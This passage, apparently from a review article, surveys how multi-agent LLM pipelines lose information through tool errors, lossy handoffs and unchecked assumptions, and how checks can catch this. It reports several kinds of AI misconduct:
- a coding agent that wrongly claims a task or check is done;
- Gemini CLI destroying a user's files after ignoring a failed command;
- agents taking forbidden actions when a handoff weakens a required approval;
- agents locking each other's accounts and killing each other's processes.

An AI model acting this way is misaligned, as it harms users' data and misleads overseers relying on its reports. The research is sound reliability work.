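The news analysis came from a nightly job that looked for patterns in about 290 notes. A malformed character in one text cut off a request to a language model while it was being written, and the incomplete request returned error 400. A logging function printed the error message to the channel the next program read its data from, and that program stored the message as a finding from the notes. Another model call, instructed to find patterns across topics, received several such messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models). The assistant then sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single operator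 that sent log messages to a separate channel.

The diluted alert concerned an evening digest that failed two days in a row. After repeated errors from its main model provider, the assistant had switched to a backup, whose free quota the daytime jobs had already used up. The backup's reply included this reason. One program wrapped the reply in a general 502 error, the next did not read the text inside it, and a third shortened what remained to "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Each step was reasonable by itself, but together they removed the information the user needed to fix the problem.

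In the 60-day incident, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access. It also blocked the investigators' diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the diagnostic software recorded this as normal. An empty list from a wrapper creates the same confusion, because the collector cannot determine whether page two had no invoices or could not be read.

The study covers a single deployment with one human operator. Wu and an AI system that helped run the assistant classified the incidents, without independent annotators. The collection also excludes failures still undiscovered at the end. The counts therefore can't show how common each class is elsewhere, but the detailed histories show that such chains of small losses occur outside the laboratory.

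### Checks before and after the call

One remedy is to test the environment instead of relying on the tool's reply. A pipeline can test preconditions, which must be true before a call, such as "the service reports 300 invoices for the quarter", and postconditions, which must be true after it, such as "the file contains 300 different invoices".

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested only postconditions. Their wrapper sends each call with an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the reply is ambiguous, as after a timeout, the wrapper waits and then reads the environment state. It retries with the same key only if the requested change is absent.

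The experiment compared this wrapper with plain retrying in 300 simulated runs, using a small Gemini model. One task was to record an invoice, and the other was to activate a customer account and send one welcome message. At the highest fault rate, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicate effects from 76% to 20% for the invoice task and from 72% to 20% for the customer task. It also raised the share of customer runs that ended correctly from 64% to 100%. But with only 25 runs per setting, two of the six reductions in duplicates were not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full wrapper (about 80% success against 72%), so the check appears to matter more than the retry.

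This wrapper would not have caught an incomplete page of invoices returned with a success code. According to the published algorithm, it accepts a clear report of success without checking the environment, and tests the postcondition only after an ambiguous reply.

SilentGuard, the system in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, checks successful replies as well. It sends extra queries whose results must be consistent. For example, the number of paid invoices plus the number of unpaid ones must equal the number of all invoices. If a service ignores the "paid" filter, the sum will normally be too large. For lists, SilentGuard compares the number of records returned with the total the service reports. If that total is correct, this check would reveal that a service had returned only 200 of 300 invoices.

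The experiment shows that detecting a fault does not by itself prevent wrong answers. Without the system, seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with silent faults. A warning that the result had failed a check reduced this only to 70.1%. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%, but it ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the failed value, only 1.7% of answers were wrong.

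SilentGuard achieves this mostly by declining to answer. When a quarter of the tasks had a fault, it answered 67% of them, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong. It also cannot detect faults that leave its checks consistent. If the invoicing service had lost page two from its own records, its total would be 200, which would match the file.

### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues added a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to watch each agent. Once an error appeared, it reviewed every step and could tell the agent to change course. Before the agent submitted its answer, code checked whether the main values appeared in the tool results and recalculated any sums, averages or counts. Only the remaining cases went to the model, which checked whether the agent had answered the right question.

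With this monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. It helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted because it detected no error. The recalculation has the same weakness as the verifier in the invoice example, which checked only the sum. The monitor added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, and one of the four agents, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer correct answers with it.

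### Reports that must state what failed

Asking the agent to be careful takes little work, but it had limited effect in two studies. Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected, which made no measurable difference for the two models tested. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. An agent can report missing data only if it notices that the data is missing. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mainly after explicit errors, but rose from 38% to 40% with partial data.

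Sethi and colleagues got much better results by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. A program can also read this line and stop the pipeline if retrieval failed. The researchers examined the prompts of nine agent frameworks, and none told the model what to do when a tool fails.

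The difference probably comes from how visible the faults are. A model choosing between "OK" and "FAILED" can detect a corrupted balance or the word "[REDACTED]", but 200 genuine invoices look fine. The status line could therefore have helped the original collector, which received the error on page two, but a collector that received an empty list from a wrapper might have written "OK" because nothing in its input showed an error.

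When one of several page requests fails, the wrapper has to preserve the failure, and the report has to list the result of each request, such as "page 1, 100 records; page 2, error; page 3, 100 records". The planner could then compare the 200 records returned with the 300 it requested. Sethi and colleagues tested one status for one value, so the effect of an itemised report remains unmeasured.

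## How a message between agents loses information

Suppose the collector in the invoice example did send an itemised report that included the error on page two. The planner then writes its own message to the analyst, and the information can get lost there. The planner might shorten the report to "200 invoices attached", which omits the error. It might write "page two had some issues", which distorts the report because a reader could assume the problem was minor and already solved. Or it might attach last month's file, which was complete at the time but is now out of date. The analyst can read any of these messages without difficulty, and none of them comes with an error message.

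### The end-to-end principle

Network engineers have dealt with a similar problem. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that a communication system cannot provide certain guarantees by itself, because only the applications at its two ends have the necessary knowledge.

Saltzer and his co-authors use as their main example a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The data can change when the first computer reads its disk, when software copies the data in memory, when the network carries it, or when the second computer writes it to disk. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these risks. They therefore propose that the receiving computer read the finished copy back from its disk and calculate a checksum, a short number that will almost certainly differ if the contents differ. The first computer compares this with the checksum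 of the original and restarts the transfer if they don't match. The program needs this check however reliable the network is, so a better network can only reduce the number of retries.

A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lacked such a check. It tested each packet of data with a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that connected its local networks, so programmers assumed their transfers were reliable. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no checksum protected them. The swaps damaged some of an operating system's source files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

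The same reasoning applies to delivery confirmations. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but applications had little use for these confirmations. Saltzer and colleagues explain that a sender wants to know whether the receiving application acted on the message, and only that application can report whether it did.

In a pipeline of agents, an end-to-end check has to cover more than the two agents that exchange a message. A checksum on the collector's file would prove that the analyst received the same 200 records the collector saved, but it wouldn't reveal that page two was missing. To find the gap, someone has to compare the file with the planner's request or the invoicing service. A checksum also can't verify a summary against its source, because the two are supposed to differ, so the receiver has to check the content instead.

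### Summaries that omit, distort or outdate

Agents often summarise their work for the next agent, and these summaries can keep facts but lose the rules on how to use them. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 scenarios in which an agent learns facts together with rules on their use, such as "do not include in the final report". Models summarised what the agent had learned for another agent, and a judge model scored how well the facts and rules were preserved, from 0 to 1. Across the ordinary summaries, GPT-5-mini scored 0.99 for facts and 0.95 for rules. With a limit of 25 words, it still scored 1.00 for facts but only 0.69 for rules. Under that limit, each model left out between 25% and 39% of the rules completely, but no facts.

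An agent can't follow a rule it never receives. When a summary contained a private fact and an explicit rule against disclosing it, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 2 of 48 outputs. It disclosed the fact in all 48 when the rule was left out, and in 44 when the rule was replaced with vague advice to "use discretion". A warning that page two is missing similarly limits how the $200,000 total should be used, and a short summary could keep the total but drop the warning. However, the study only tested privacy rules, so the rates may not apply to other kinds of warnings.

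One remedy is to put the rules in fixed fields that a program can read. Disclosures fell to 0 of 48 when the researchers supplied correct fields listing who may see each fact, but GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 of 48 outputs when they reversed the entries. A field labelled "complete" would therefore protect the analyst only if the collector filled it in correctly.

A message can also keep a warning but weaken it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated office tasks in which a reviewer correctly found that an action lacked a required approval, a second model call wrote the handoff, and a third chose what to do next. In one case, the handoff described the missing security approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The last agent acknowledged that the approval was missing but requested the forbidden action anyway.

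When the handoff left a later agent to settle the approval, it weakened or lost the requirement in 76.7% of cases, and 60.8% ended in a forbidden action. Neither happened when the handoff repeated the reviewer's finding directly. The rates partly reflect the instructions, which required the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and allowed it to proceed if the handoff contained only a caveat.

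Sun and colleagues also used 64 base handoffs to test ways of preventing forbidden actions. Restoring the full requirement reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. An instruction to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6% but left the handoffs unchanged, so another agent that read them later could still take a forbidden action.

Outdated information is harder to recognise because it was once true. *STALE* (2026) tested the memory of AI assistants in 400 scenarios where newer information conflicted with an older memory. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always apply the update, and questions that presupposed the old information easily misled them. These tests concerned a single assistant, and an analyst that receives last month's invoice file is in a worse position because it may never have seen anything newer.

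These losses can grow over several handoffs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's score for rules fell by a further 0.38 between the first and last of three handoffs when each agent recalled only part of the previous summary. When agents received the full summary, there was no clear decline. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examined agents passing on rules they had worked out themselves. Across six models, most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record removed that loss. A planner could therefore write to the verifier from the collector's original log instead of the analyst's account of it.

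### An experiment with damaged messages

These studies examined single handoffs or short chains. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages in complete workflows and recorded what happened afterwards. They used 100 tasks of five kinds: shopping on a simulated website, administering an online shop, answering questions from a Reddit-style forum, repairing software, and office work in a simulated company.

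The agents ran on AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, in three arrangements:

- In the sequential workflow, a planner sends a request to a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to an agent that makes the final decision.
- The flat workflow has the same chain and a direct route that takes the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor assigns the task to the worker, then checks the returned evidence and makes the decision.

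A program could intercept messages before the receiver read them at three points: the request to the worker, the observation returned by a tool or website, and the worker's handoff of evidence. The program left the initial assignment unchanged because the agents might never start working together without it.

The main experiment used six faults. In one, the request to the worker was lost. In the other five, the evidence handoff arrived incomplete, arrived with a changed meaning, was replaced by an old message, missed its deadline, or never arrived. With three models and three repetitions, this gave 16,200 planned runs with a fault. The fault did not reach its target in 318 of them, which left 15,882. The researchers also ran each combination of task, model and workflow without a fault, to separate the damage done by the fault from failures that would have happened anyway.

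Of the 15,882 runs, 80.2% failed. The failure rate varied little between kinds of fault, from 73.4% for missed deadlines to 85.5% for incomplete messages. In 1,457 runs, the fault demonstrably affected a later step but the run still succeeded.

### Faults that gave no signal

The kinds of fault differed much more in whether anyone could notice them. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues after the fault, with no immediate rejection or stop, and eventually fails. The traces contained enough detail to judge this for 8,335 failures, about two thirds of the total, and 1,722 of those (20.7%) were silent.

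| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with a changed meaning | 26.3% |
| Old evidence arrives in place of new | 10.0% |
| Request to the worker never arrives | 2.3% |
| Evidence never arrives | 0% |
| Evidence misses its deadline | 0% |

An incomplete message still gives the receiver something to process, whereas a lost message leaves it with nothing to work on, and the workflow stalls or reports a problem. Similarly, in the tool experiments in the previous section, partial data misled agents more often than error messages did.

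The overall figure of 20.7% depends on the choice of faults, since three of the six kinds were lost or late messages. An experiment with incomplete messages alone would have given 76.2%. Neither number is comparable with the 75% in *MAESTRO*, which counted failures that arose without deliberately introduced faults.

In one of the forum tasks, the fault removed three required fields from the worker's evidence before it reached the verifier. The message was still in the correct format, and the verifier accepted it, although the task's rules called for rejection. The workflow recorded no problem, continued, and later failed.

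However, the agents' answer in this run was correct. The run counted as a failure because, for some tasks, the success measure also requires the supporting evidence to arrive. The published rates don't separate correct answers without evidence from wrong answers, so incomplete messages may have led to wrong answers much less often than the failure rate suggests. The verifier still made a mistake, because it would also have accepted the message if the missing fields had contradicted the answer.

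This success measure also helps explain why the most harmful fault differed between tasks. In the flat workflow, incomplete evidence caused every software repair run to fail, while evidence with a changed meaning caused only 3.1% to fail. In shopping, incomplete evidence caused 53.0% of runs to fail and evidence with a changed meaning caused 99.6% to fail. According to Zhou and colleagues, the repair tasks need explicit evidence for the final decision, whereas a shopping agent may already have acted when the changed evidence prevents the workflow from accepting the action.

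### A second route for the evidence

The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Most of this difference comes from the flat workflow's second route, which delivered the worker's evidence directly and unaltered, since the injected fault hit only the message to the verifier. The flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the sequential workflow's when the evidence handoff was lost, and 42.3 points higher when the evidence arrived with a changed meaning.

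When the fault occurred earlier, the gap was less than one point. A worker that never receives its request has no evidence to send along either route, and a worker that receives a wrong observation sends the same error along both. In the invoice pipeline, a direct route from the collector to the writer would help if the planner dropped the error message from its summary. It wouldn't help if the collector's software had replaced page two with an empty list, because both routes would then carry the same 200 invoices.

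The 53.0% is a favourable estimate of what a second route can do, because five of the six faults occurred after the routes split and the main experiment never damaged the second route. In a real system, the same software bug or a summary that cuts too much could affect both.

A workflow can also recover lost information by retrieving data again. On the shop administration tasks, the sequential and hierarchical workflows still succeeded in 35% to 76% of runs after losing an observation, depending on the model. Of 110 such runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 82 later received another table of data from the site, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs that received no later table all failed. When an evidence handoff was lost instead, the agents made no further tool calls, and both workflows failed every time.

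The second route did little to reduce silent failures. In the runs that Zhou and colleagues could match across workflows, the failure rate fell from 94.6% in the sequential workflow to 32.1% in the flat one, but the share of runs that failed silently fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%. Silent failures therefore made up about half of the remaining failures, so an operator who sees few error messages from a pipeline with two routes can't conclude that few errors are left.

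Changing the model helped much less than changing the workflow. In a set of 1,408 matched cases, switching to another model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat workflow rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. (These gains are smaller than the 53.0% would suggest because the cases come from a different set of runs, which apparently included more faults from before the routes divide.) A better model may make better use of the information it has, but it cannot use a message it never received. The comparison covered only DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, with 27 and 9 billion parameters, so one of the largest models might notice more of the incomplete messages. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), a separate fault-injection study, also found that stronger models were not uniformly more robust, and that workflows with feedback loops withstood over 40% of the faults that made linear ones collapse.

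A study of a single agent that diagnosed computer faults provides further support. In *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) discovered that their own harness cut long tool results at a fixed length, which removed whatever was near the end. In a controlled comparison, the agent named the faulty process in all 15 runs with the cut and in 14 of 15 without it. The cut did not reduce accuracy because the process also appeared in other results, but the median number of tool calls was 68 with the cut and 53 without it. In another test, where the faulty process did not appear in other results, the agent was right in none of five runs with the cut and in three of six without it.

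### Resending, checking and fetching again

In another 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. The first resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence contains what the task requires and fetches the evidence again if it doesn't.

| Fault | Success without protection | With resending | With evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost message | 0% | 100% | No reported gain |
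| Duplicate message | 0% | 100% | No reported gain |
| Incomplete evidence | 55.6% | Little change | 100% |
| Evidence with a corrupted identity | 50.0% | Little change | 100% |

Of the 106 failures that occurred without protection, resending fixed 67.9% and the evidence check fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Resending can't help with incomplete evidence because the workflow gets no signal that anything is missing. The evidence check was less dramatic on the forum tasks, but with incomplete evidence it still raised the success rate from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault.

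The check requires knowing what a complete message contains. In the experiment, each task specified the required evidence in advance, as the postcondition "300 different invoices" would for the analyst. If the analyst rejects a file with 200 invoices and asks the collector to send it again, it will get the same 200, so somebody has to request page two from the invoicing service.

The researchers tested the limits of this protection by extending the fault to more and more of the workflow. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 18, without protection and with both methods combined.

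| Where the evidence was corrupted | Sequential workflow | Flat workflow |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0, then 18 | 18, then 18 |
| First handoff and every recovery attempt | 0, then 0 | 18, then 18 |
| Every route | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

When every available source has the same error, a check can still reject the bad evidence, but there is no correct evidence to replace it with. Rejecting it at least turns a silent failure into an explicit one.

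Fetching evidence again takes time and costs money, so it makes sense to do it only after a check fails. This saved two web requests per fault-free run, or 13% to 15% of the total, compared with a version that always fetched everything twice, and the success rate stayed the same.

Checks at handoffs are useful even when the final answers are right. In one set of faulty runs, the unprotected flat workflow succeeded every time, but an agent accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of the runs. The evidence check eliminated these wrong acceptances, which a test of the final result could not have detected.

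Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, observed the same gap in groups of agents that pooled medical or disaster reports, some of which were misleading. On average, the groups answered 64.7% of questions correctly but scored 43.1% for the accuracy of the shared information they left behind. Many of the questions didn't involve the false facts. When the researchers asked for broader clinical plans based on the shared information, 43% of the plans from corrupted records conflicted with plans based on the correct facts. In a pipeline that keeps its files for the next quarter, an incomplete invoice file could cause errors long after the completion of a report that didn't depend on it.

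### Message faults outside the laboratory

Zhou and colleagues planted their faults, as was done with the tool faults, so their results can't show how often messages go wrong in ordinary use. They also ran all of their workflows on AutoGen, and other frameworks may handle bad messages differently.

Their tests of network faults suggest that readable messages with missing or altered content are more likely to come from the agents and their software than from the network. The researchers disturbed the connection in 3,600 runs, for example by delaying, losing or corrupting packets, and 36.0% of these runs had no tracked effect on the messages agents received. Delays and losses did reach the agents, often as timeouts, but corrupted packets never led an agent to accept a corrupted message.

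A late message can also slow a run by more than its own delay. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets developers delay, drop or shorten messages in their own systems. When the researchers delayed one message in ChatDev by a second, the run took an average of 59 seconds longer. The median increase was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average, and some of them might have been slow anyway.

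Public bug reports give a rough idea of the problems developers encounter. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classified 944 closed issues from 21 projects, and only 2.6% concerned communication between agents. The share involving lost information is probably higher, because some of those issues were classified differently. In one project, for example, a user's files never reached the tools when the system streamed its output, and the study counts this as an implementation problem. Like the incident reports discussed earlier, bug reports also omit faults that nobody noticed.

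A harness can cut tool results for a long time in ordinary use without anyone noticing, as happened with the one Sehgal and colleagues examined. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model saw them. Among the shortened results, one list reached the model in 4.7% of calls and a neighbouring list in 99.3%, only because of their positions in the text. Two of the seven agent frameworks they surveyed cut tool results in a similar way. In a separate set of runs, 98 of 554 workers passed on no findings, and the rest of the system could not distinguish this from a report that there was nothing to find.

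## How agents act on assumptions they have not checked

Even a message that arrives intact leaves something out, and the receiving agent has to fill the gap before it can act. When the analyst in the invoice example opens a file of 200 invoices, it assumes they are all the invoices for the quarter, although nobody told it so. An assumption here is anything an agent's next step depends on but its context doesn't establish.

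Agents have to make assumptions, and many of these are harmless. In a pipeline, though, a reader can't tell from the text which statements were checked. The collector might write "The file contains the quarter's invoices" after comparing the file with the invoicing service, or only because it expected the download to work. A form with a field for the number of invoices would show a blank if nobody had counted them, but a sentence without the number still looks complete. Reid and colleagues note that natural language conveys confidence and uncertainty poorly, and that an agent that receives an ambiguous message may invent the missing details.

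An assumption also seems more authoritative as it passes from one agent to the next. When the analyst writes "total for the quarter: $200,000", it has calculated the sum but only assumed that the sum covers the quarter. The verifier and the writer receive both claims in one phrase, with nothing to show that one is an assumption.

The assumptions in such a pipeline concern four different matters, and different information settles each of them.

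| What the assumption concerns | Example in the invoice pipeline | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the request | The collector takes "invoices" to include cancelled ones | The planner's answer to a question |
| Whether an earlier subtask is finished | The analyst takes 200 invoices for the full set | The number of invoices the planner requested |
| What another agent knows | The planner supposes that the analyst knows there should be 300 | The number itself, written into the handoff |
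| Who else is changing a shared resource | The analyst supposes that nobody is adding to the file while it reads | The state of the file just before and just after the addition |

### What the request means

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes experiments with groups of its Claude models, gives the example of an agent told to "buy me new shoes". Any reasonable person would understand that the buyer also cares about size, price and delivery date, but the agent might follow the instruction literally and ignore all three. The MAST taxonomy classifies acting on such an unclear request without asking a question as a failure to ask for clarification.

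In a pipeline, a misreading at the start can go unnoticed through every later step. Suppose the planner wants cancelled invoices left out, but the collector includes them. The analyst then adds them up and the verifier confirms the sum, because both work from the collector's file. To find the mistake, someone would have to check that file against what the planner intended.

The sender and receiver of a message can also understand the same word differently. Reid and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent that manages a power grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "now stable". The first agent means that the substation is out of immediate danger but still fragile. The second takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and invites residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

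In conversation, a person can correct such a misreading in the next message. A first-hand account from 2026, *I told a sub-agent to check before committing. Minutes later, I didn't*, points out that a written brief for an unattended agent allows no such follow-up. Its narrator wanted an agent to leave one finished file alone while it processed several hundred others, and described the file as "out of scope". An automatic guard stopped the brief because agents also use such vague phrases to excuse skipped work. The narrator then spelled out that the agent must not touch the file, merge it into anything or delete it.

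### Whether an earlier step is finished

The analyst's mistake is of this kind, and a well-known case from July 2025 shows how much damage it can do. The case involved one agent, Google's Gemini CLI, which carries out a user's instructions by running commands on his or her computer. There was no handoff to another agent, so the unchecked assumption concerned the agent's own previous step. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

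1. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder.
2. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.
3. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed.
4. The agent moved the files one by one. If the destination of a move does not exist, Windows gives the file the destination's name instead. Each file therefore received the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.
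5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the changes. It looked for the files in a folder that had never existed, and then told him that it had lost his data.

On this account, the moves produced no error that could have stopped the agent. Each was a valid renaming, but the missing folder made an otherwise harmless command destructive. Gupta blames the lack of a "read-after-write" check, which means reading something back after changing it. The agent could have listed the folder's contents before the first move, which would have revealed that the folder was missing whether the failed command had returned an error message or nothing.

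The explanation comes from Gupta, who published a record of his session along with a bug report. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* therefore attributes its account of the events to his report and does not present them as established.

A visible error message does not always prevent this mistake. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which analyses 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, describes one in which an agent had to set up a shared folder for a research group. Its commands failed repeatedly because the computer lacked the program for running them with administrator rights. The agent then reported that it had set up the folder and its permissions.

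### What another agent knows

Psychologists have long studied a related problem in human groups with "hidden profile" tasks. All members of a group receive the same facts favouring a wrong choice, and each also receives a fact that nobody else has. The group can find the right answer only by combining the facts that individual members hold. A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that groups talked much more about the facts everyone had than about those only one person had, and chose correctly less often than groups in which every member had all the facts.

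Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) turned this into a test for language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, and East Town, through a tunnel, have good shelter, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a huge fire blocks the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the driveway up North Hill. No single fact settles the question, so an agent that assumes the others have the same information has little reason to mention its own.

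Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Larger groups did worse. The agents could combine facts once somebody had mentioned them, but they failed to consider what others might know and had not yet said. People also found this difficult. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts reached 60.4%. For GPT-4.1, discussion raised accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

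The tasks are designed to make the shared facts misleading, so these rates do not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. The researchers also selected 57 of the 65 tasks because GPT-4.1 nearly always failed them without the missing facts and nearly always succeeded with them.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment with newer models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in matters such as hiring, investment and buying property, discussed them, and voted. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so in only 17% to 36% of episodes, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. With two options, a coin toss would have beaten every group except those of Mythos 5, which shows how strongly the shared facts pulled the agents towards the wrong one. (A tied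 vote gave neither option a majority, which lowers the figures somewhat.)

According to Anthropic, an agent that has the decisive fact may never mention it, or may mention it and then let it drop once the others agree. The same can happen in the invoice pipeline, where every agent can see a file of genuine invoices that add up to $200,000, but only the collector knows that its request for page two failed. If the collector says nothing because it assumes that the planner already knows about the error, or that the error doesn't matter, the others have no reason to ask.

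### How coding agents misjudged their partners

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to build something together, whereas the agents in the hidden-profile tests only had to talk and vote. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents must each add a different feature to the same piece of software. The features are compatible, but they usually require changes to the same or closely connected code. The agents work on separate copies, see only their own assignment, and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

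GPT-5 completed 315 of the tasks when one agent built both features and 183 when two agents shared the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 307 to 168. The paper reports losses ranging from 30% to about 50%, depending on the measure, and its raw counts of completed tasks fall by 46% across all five models. In a small trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. All five models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

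Removing the messaging tool did not significantly change the agents' success rate. For most of the models, messages reduced conflicting edits because the agents used them to agree on who would edit which lines. But the agents often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code had to share.

To find out why the pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

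- In 42%, an agent had clearly announced what it was doing, and its partner acted as if it had not. In one run, an agent announced where it would insert a block of code. The other had received the message but proceeded as though that code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, with a tick. The partner relied on this, but the merged code did not contain the check.
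- In 26%, communication itself broke down. One agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no reply, so both continued on their own assumptions.

The exact shares mean little because there were only 50 runs and the causes depend on the reader's interpretation. In the largest group, however, the agent had received the necessary information, so better message delivery would not have helped. Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may partly explain why agents disregard what a partner has told them. Developers train models to resist claims they cannot verify, since a user may be trying to mislead them, but an agent with a partner has to rely on claims about work it cannot see. The paper does not test this hypothesis.

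In the run with the missing check, the partner, like the analyst, made an assumption about finished work. It could not open the other agent's copy of the code, and the report included nothing it could verify, such as the changed lines.

### Who else is changing a shared resource

An agent working alone can assume that everything in its workspace is its own. When a second agent shares the workspace, that assumption can become false at any moment without either agent being notified.

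The narrator who wrote the "out of scope" brief describes such a case involving git, a program that records successive versions of a set of files. A user first adds changes to a waiting area called the index, and a "commit" then records everything in the index as a new version. All agents working in the same copy of the files share one index.

The narrator sent an agent to work on a set of files and warned it to inspect the index before every commit, because other agents might be using the same index. Two other agents were already deleting files from that set and had staged some of the deletions but had not finished. Minutes later, the narrator added two files and committed them without inspecting the index. The commit also recorded changes to 32 files that belonged to the other two agents.

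Nothing was lost, because somebody had already confirmed that the deleted content was safe in its new location. If a replacement had still been incomplete, the commit would have recorded the deletion of the only finished version. The narrator had just written the rule down for another agent, but skipped the check because a commit of two files seemed harmless. The narrator concludes that the check has to run for every commit, even one that seems safe.

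Agents built on the same model may collide more often than people would, because they tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once and asked them to build a game together, 18 of them created a separate line of work under the same name, "mvp-game-loop", which was a sensible choice for an agent working alone.

Agents that assume they are working alone can, on discovering others, assume without checking that the others are hostile. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. All the models it tested quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, although each agent was following its own instructions. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. Some groups worked out what was happening, removed the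 harmful code and asked a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 episodes ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all.

### Asking, stating, confirming and assigning ownership

An agent can check a doubtful assumption by asking about it, but this only helps if someone answers. In *CooperBench*, runs without conflicting edits had about two planning messages for every question, and runs with conflicts had 1.3. Khatua and colleagues interpret the higher share of questions as a symptom of trouble rather than a cause. In some successful pairs, one agent made its question easier to answer by setting out two complete alternatives, with each partner's tasks, so that the other only had to choose. The analyst could similarly ask the planner, "Are these 200 invoices the full quarter, or should I wait for more?"

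An agent that cannot wait for an answer can state what it has assumed or left unchecked. In the account of the shared index, an agent had built a security control to keep one group's data hidden from another, and reported that 911 tests had passed, 29 had been skipped and none had failed. The skipped tests needed a live database, and one of them was the only test of the new control. The agent stated in its report that it had not tested against a live database, and gave the command for doing so. When somebody ran the test, it failed. A summary that said only "tests pass" would have been accurate about the tests that ran, but the faulty control would have gone into use.

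Confirmation goes from the receiver back to the sender. As the ARPANET's users found, proof of delivery gives little indication of what the receiver will do with a message. The planner would learn nothing useful if the analyst replied only "received", but if the analyst replied "I have 200 invoices and will treat them as the full quarter", the planner could object, because it has the correct count of 300. In *CooperBench*, when successful pairs divided their roles, both agents explicitly confirmed the division.

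Agents that share resources can agree in advance on who may change what. In *CooperBench*, edits conflicted in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan with its first message and in 51.5% of the others. Agents also mentioned line numbers more often in runs without conflicts, an average of 32.6 times compared with 22.5 in runs with conflicts. These comparisons are observational, so they cannot prove that the plans prevented the conflicts, but the advantage of early planning held in seven of eight groups of tasks sorted by difficulty.

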